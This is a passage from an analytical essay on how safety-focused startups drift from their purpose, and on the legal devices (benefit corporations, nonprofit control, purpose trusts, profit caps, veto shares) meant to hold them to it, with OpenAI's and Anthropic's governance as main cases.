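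Supporters of defence sales can point out that armed forces also protect people. A government that sees tanks gathering at its border has time to move civilians, and a drone can search a building without risking a soldier's life. Military orders can also pay for products that other customers later use. Planet's finance chief, Ashley Johnson, says that services the company first built for defence customers, such as ship tracking, are now opening up commercial uses. In biosecurity, an army may be one of the few customers willing to buy protection every year against a rare disease.

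Critics reply that a military customer wants an advantage over somebody else, and often secrecy. The company may still sell to civilians, but it puts them second when their interests conflict with the military's, as Planet did with journalists when it restricted its images. Staff who joined to monitor forests may leave. Charities may not trust a supplier that also works for an intelligence agency, a risk Premise considered serious enough to go to court over.

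The argument is easier to settle product by product than for defence as a whole. An army that buys a vaccine makes no civilian less safe, and a larger order may lower the price for everybody. But when an intelligence agency buys an exploit, everyone who uses the flawed software stays exposed, including people in its own country. Satellite images are harder to classify because people can use the same image to expose a massacre or to plan one. The terms of sale matter most for these images, especially who can see them, how soon, and who decides.

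A safety company could accept military money and keep its purpose if civilians got the same product at the same time. Some military contracts would prevent this, for example by giving the army exclusive use of a pathogen detector or forbidding the maker to publish its findings.

### What came before the change

| Company | Change | What seems to have come first | Effect on the original benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
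| Amyris | Fuel to cosmetics | Fuel cost too much to sell at a profit | Mostly lost |
| Crusoe | Waste gas to AI data centres | A much larger market appeared | Passed to a new owner |
| Planet Labs | Environmental images to mainly defence | Military demand grew while civilian demand was weak | Continues, with less public access to some war images |
| Skydio | Consumers to police and armed forces | Strong competition and new government demand | None to lose |
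| X-Mode | Drinking safety to location data | Users paid almost nothing | Lost, and users exposed to new risks |
| Premise | Price surveys to intelligence work | Unclear, though a new chief executive arrived before the military work became public | Surveys continued, with hidden risks to workers |
| Endgame | Exploits to protection | Exploits were a poor business, and the chief executive disliked them | Safety improved |

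These changes most often began with weak civilian demand. Amyris and X-Mode could not earn enough from their original target customers, Skydio had a much cheaper rival, and Planet lost an important environmental contract. Crusoe's original business, by contrast, still had enough value for NYDIG to buy it. A guaranteed customer for Amyris's fuel might have kept the company making it, but no ordinary subsidy for burning waste gas could have matched what AI developers were willing to pay Crusoe.

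Direct pressure from investors is harder to find, partly because boards meet in private and founders have good reason not to complain about their funders. The clearest sign is at Endgame, where a venture firm's partner took over and moved the company towards safety. But investors can influence a company without giving an order. Drunk Mode was a popular app that a student with no staff could have kept going as a hobby, but once the company had 14 employees and $1 million of outside money, it needed a business that could grow.

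The views of founders and managers then affected which new business they chose. X-Mode might have sold its app to universities or charged bars to advertise in it. Those ideas could have failed, but weak demand did not force X-Mode to sell data on people's movements without telling them who would buy it. Similarly, Fick could have kept selling exploits alongside protection, as some of Endgame's rivals might have done.

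These histories cannot show how often safety companies abandon their purpose, because reporters favour dramatic cases. An estimate based on them could be far too high. Suppose 50 of 500 safety startups abandon their purpose, and reporters write about 20 of those 50 but only 5 of the other 450. Anyone who relied on the articles would conclude that 80 per cent of safety startups abandon their purpose, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

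The error could also go the other way, because reporters may never notice a company that quietly stops maintaining an unprofitable safeguard. X-Mode's military sales became widely known only after journalists investigated them. All seven companies had outside investors, so comparing them cannot show whether similar companies without investors would have changed less.

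## Legal devices for holding a company to its purpose

A founder who fears mission drift or an unwelcome sale can build limits into the company's charter, ownership structure or contracts. The value of each limit depends on who can enforce it and whether they can afford to.

### How the devices work

The mildest device is the public benefit corporation. In Delaware, its directors must weigh profit, the stated purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The company must report to shareholders on its purpose at least every two years, but the report can stay private and nobody outside has to review it, according to Variant's *AI Governance*. Shareholders can drop the status by a simple majority. If directors fail to weigh these interests, only shareholders can sue, not the people a pathogen detector protects, for example. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must hold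 at least 2 per cent of the shares.

Public benefit corporation status matters most in a sale. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control, courts expect them to seek the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation may accept less from a buyer who would keep the product going, but the law does not require them to.

A nonprofit can also control the company and choose its directors. The nonprofit's board has a legal duty to its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general can sue the board for neglecting that duty. This gives the public an enforcer with no shares in the company, although an attorney general has thousands of other charities to watch.

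A trust can hold a special share that elects directors but carries no right to profits. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which its trustees must manage for a stated aim instead of for particular beneficiaries (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that the trust agreement lets it be enforced by the company and some long-standing groups of shareholders, the same people the trust is supposed to restrain.

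A profit cap limits what investors can earn, so they gain less from cutting corners. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit. The limit was generous, since very few startups return that much.

A veto share, often called a golden share, lets its holder block a sale or a change of purpose. The protection it gives depends heavily on how the veto is worded. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. A veto over mergers, asset sales and exclusive licences would not have stopped that deal.

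A company can also limit what customers do with its product through conditions in the licence. It can sue a customer who breaks them, but it or a later buyer of the company can also waive them. OpenAI originally excluded AGI from the technology it licensed to Microsoft, but in October 2025 the two companies agreed to extend Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI. An irrevocable open-source licence is harder to undo, because the owner can stop updating the software but cannot take back the version people already have.

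Investors with a social purpose can write it into their contracts. *Contracts with (Social) Benefits* (Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, 2020) examined contracts of this kind. Few of the funds tied managers' pay directly to social impact, and most kept the usual financial incentives, although on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory a bonus for profit alone would draw effort away from the social goal. To protect that goal, the funds relied on other terms about impact and on changes to governance. A contract might, for example, require a detector company to report how many hospitals use its product, or to get the investor's consent before changing its main business.

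New Private Markets' *How to bake impact into the paperwork* reports that Jeffers and Tucker, two of the researchers on a study of 207 contracts, found no evidence of "widespread greenwashing". Funds with higher profit goals had tighter terms on both profit and impact. The study did not examine whether the parties kept their promises. Only the parties can enforce such a contract, and investors who have knowingly accepted lower returns for a social purpose have more reason than others to do so.

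### Weiss's case against relying on structure

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Gad Weiss, 2026) argues that these devices restrain AI startups less than they appear to. It focuses on giving control to outsiders, capping profits and using unusual legal forms.

Weiss argues that outsiders with formal control of a company may not use it, because other people control what the company needs. Venture investors can withhold the next round of funding. A large technology company may supply both money and computing power. A well-known founder can threaten to leave and take the best staff. A director who cares only about the public might therefore approve a risky release, because otherwise the company would fail and a less careful rival would take its place.

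The outsiders may also be worse judges of danger than the founders. They have less reason to ignore a flaw in a product, but they usually know less about how it works. To address part of this problem, Fan and Nguyen propose legally requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board.

Investors can get around a profit cap by earning money in other ways. Suppose a cloud company invests $100 million in a startup and can earn at most $500 million from its shares. The startup then buys $1 billion of computing a year from the cloud company, which earns $300 million a year from those sales at a 30 per cent profit margin. In two years the cloud company makes $600 million, more than the cap allows it to earn from its shares, and none of it counts toward the cap. Other large companies invest mainly to get early access to the technology, and a cap does not limit that access either.

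A cap on returns can even lead investors to oppose caution. Suppose an investor's shares are now worth $480 million. Delaying a product for more safety work is equally likely to raise their value to $960 million, because customers trust the company more, or cut it to $200 million. Without a cap, the investor would have $580 million on average after a delay, and so supports it. With a cap of $500 million, the average falls to $350 million, and the investor prefers to release now. But the same cap would also make the investor oppose a reckless release with the same odds and payoffs, so a cap could make the company either more or less safe overall.

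Weiss thinks unusual legal forms add little, because directors of an ordinary company can already justify spending on safety as good for the company's long-term value. That argument works when safety helps the company, but it is much weaker when nearly all the benefit goes to other people. It would be especially hard to make if the company were turning down its best offer with little cash left.

He also warns that investors may avoid a company they cannot control, and that engineers may prefer a rival whose shares have no cap. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations from 2013 to 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall. But few founders chose the form, so the figures do not show how many of these companies investors turned away.

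The best reply to Weiss is that formal control can be useful even if it does not always prevail. A company needs certain signatures to merge, change its charter or convert a charity's assets, and anyone who can withhold one can bargain. Informal pressure can protect the mission as well as undermine it, because staff who joined for the mission can threaten to leave if the company abandons it. Weiss calls the idea fragile, not inherently flawed, and declines to judge OpenAI's or Anthropic's version. In a shorter article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he suggests that the structures may do more to advertise a commitment to safety than to enforce it.

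### OpenAI's board and its successor

OpenAI's 2023 crisis is Weiss's main example of formal control failing. Its nonprofit board, which had no duty to investors, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered Altman a job leading a new AI team, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and investors considered writing off their stakes. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

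The board had all the legal power it needed but could not make its decision last. The case is not a clear test of safety against profit, because an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that guardians who do not answer to investors can harm the mission as well as the investment, according to a summary by Governance Intelligence. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the social mission, and the two later fought in court over sales in Israel and the occupied West Bank. Several prominent safety researchers left OpenAI after its board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. That crisis gives some support both to Fried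 and Reiter's worry that guardians will use their power badly and to Weiss's worry that they will be too weak.

OpenAI's restructuring is better evidence for the reply to Weiss. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give its nonprofit a large shareholding instead of control. Reuters had reported that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI restructuring and removing the profit cap within two years, so investors had a strong interest in the change. Researchers, former employees and legal experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring that October without objection from either attorney general.

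The investors seem to have got the financial terms they wanted. Shareholders now own ordinary stock whose value rises with the company's, and the caps on their returns are gone, according to press reports. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept more than it would have under the first plan, probably because the attorneys general had a charity to protect. An ordinary company with the same critics would have had much less reason to listen to them.

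The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker notes that the chief executive or a delegate still makes the ordinary decision to release, so the committee has to intervene to stop a release. It therefore needs to learn of a danger in time, and outside assessments such as Transluce's could help.

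Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. These appointments make the committee more independent, although its members still depend on the company for most of their information.

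### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it created its trust in 2023. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors.

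In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the stock market, and its charter now divides control between the trust and the seven founders. The trust's single share elects four of the seven directors. The founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects the other three. The founders' share lapses if the group holding it has fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ordinary shareholders can hardly affect any vote, so they have little formal power to push for faster profits.

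The trust could lose its board majority. One of its four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust names somebody to that seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. If a designated director sided with the founders, the committee and employees could therefore keep that director in office against the trust's wishes, giving the founders' side four of the seven votes. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

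The trust has also left some of its power unused. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The vacancy may have been harmless, but the trust went months without the majority it was created to provide. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie in most cases, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops 2026).

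*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust receives advance notice of certain major actions and can respond through its directors. A trustee who thought a model was too dangerous to release could advise the company or help replace directors, but could not stop the release directly. The current trustees are a global health leader, a national security expert, a former central banker and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, a concern similar to Weiss's worry about competence.

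Weiss's other worry, about suppliers, also applies to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance it and bought about $1 billion of its shares at the listing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. The company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which raised about $117 billion more, so the commitments are more than three times its cash. Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon mostly hold shares without votes, but commitments of that size give Anthropic a strong reason to keep selling its products regardless of what its trustees think.

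Anthropic has given up revenue at least once to keep its stated limits on the use of its model, Claude. In July 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, which later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that also threatened its sales to military contractors. A federal court ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

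The $200 million contract was worth little more than a day's revenue to Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The label could have cost the company far more, so the refusal is better evidence of commitment than the contract's value suggests. But Anthropic's managers made the decision, and there is no public sign that the trust had to force it on them. The case shows that a limit on use can hold when the people in charge believe in it and the company has plenty of other customers.

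### The dispute about drift

*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses OpenAI and Anthropic in terms of "amoral drift", an idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. For example, a company might have 1,000 equal shareholders, each of whom would give up $500 to keep a safeguard. A bidder who plans to drop the safeguard offers each of them $100 more than their shares are worth. Each shareholder knows that one sale will hardly affect the outcome, so they all take the $100 and lose a safeguard that was worth $500 to each of them. A trust or veto share can prevent this because its holder decides for everyone.

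Critics of OpenAI can point to the removal of its profit caps and the departure of safety staff. Its defenders can answer that it needed far more capital than donors would give, and that the Foundation still controls the board. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its direction, but their company now faces a similar charge. Mowshowitz says Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its listing documents, and that it will slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry does. A promise to slow down alone would demand a greater sacrifice and might achieve little if rivals carried on, but a promise that depends on rivals is very easy to keep. The Pentagon dispute counts against the claim that Anthropic has simply put money first.

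Other companies have changed course with less argument. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation after about a year, according to Gadinis (2026). Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in 2015 with a certificate from the nonprofit B Lab for its social and environmental standards. In 2017, as activist investors complained about its spending, the board replaced the chief executive and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff. That November, Etsy said it would give up the certificate because keeping it required becoming a public benefit corporation. Its share price had almost tripled by the end of 2018, so investors had little reason to regret the change. Etsy kept some commitments, and in 2019 it began offsetting the emissions from its deliveries.

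The French food company Danone kept its legal form under similar pressure. In 2020 its shareholders voted by more than 99 per cent to write a social mission into its articles. Nine months later, after activist funds criticised its returns, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change. The mission stayed in the articles, but a new chief executive would decide how much to spend on it.

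### An offer from the developer being tested

Suppose a startup tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It has $5.4 million in cash and loses $600,000 a month, so it can last nine months. Its largest customer, an AI developer, offers to buy it for $60 million and use its tools internally. Investors have put in $20 million and own half the company, and the founders and staff own the rest.

Each side would receive $30 million. If the startup refuses and later sells its equipment and code for $4 million, the investors, who are paid first, get all of it, and the founders and staff get nothing. The developer also pays the startup $300,000 a month for testing. If the developer takes offence and cancels, the startup's monthly loss rises to $900,000 and its cash lasts six months.

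| Device | Who decides | Who can object | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The board, then a majority of shareholders' votes | Investors with a veto | Investors may refuse to put in more money |
| Public benefit corporation | The same people, but directors must weigh the purpose | Shareholders with at least 2 per cent | Directors have a better legal defence, but no more cash |
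| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board | The state attorney general | The nonprofit must find money or let the company close |
| Trust that elects most directors | The board, then shareholders | Trustees, by replacing directors | Investors may refuse to put in more money |
| Profit cap of five times | The same people as with no device | Nobody new | Nothing changes, since $30 million is far below the $100 million cap |
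| Veto share | The board and shareholders, if the holder agrees | The holder | The developer can try to hire the staff instead |
| Limits on use in licences | The same people as with no device | Customers whose licences the new owner breaks | The limits last as long as the company enforces them |
| Purpose clause in an investment contract | The board and shareholders, plus the investor if the contract requires consent | That investor | The investor may have to fund the company or watch it close |

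Nonprofit control, the trust and the veto share can each stop the merger. A purpose clause can too, if it requires the investor's consent. The trust works because the directors it elects can refuse to approve the merger. None of these devices can make engineers stay, though. The developer can get most of what it wanted by hiring the ten best testers at large salaries and buying a non-exclusive licence to the tools, and other customers would still lose an independent tester.

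Money would change the outcome more than another clause would. If a foundation held the veto share and could also lend the startup $10.8 million, the startup could survive another year without the developer's fees and use the time to find other customers. The founders would have to arrange the loan in advance, because a lender who hears about it when the startup has three months of cash left can demand almost any terms. Variant similarly advises founders to arrange control early, because they can give it up easily at the start but find it harder to reassign after later funding rounds.

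If the foundation has no money, refusing the offer may only delay the loss. The foundation would probably do better to use its veto to bargain. It could agree to the sale if the developer released the existing tests under an open-source licence, let staff finish and publish the assessments already under way, and paid another organisation to maintain the tests for three years. The developer might accept, since those conditions would cost it far less than $60 million.
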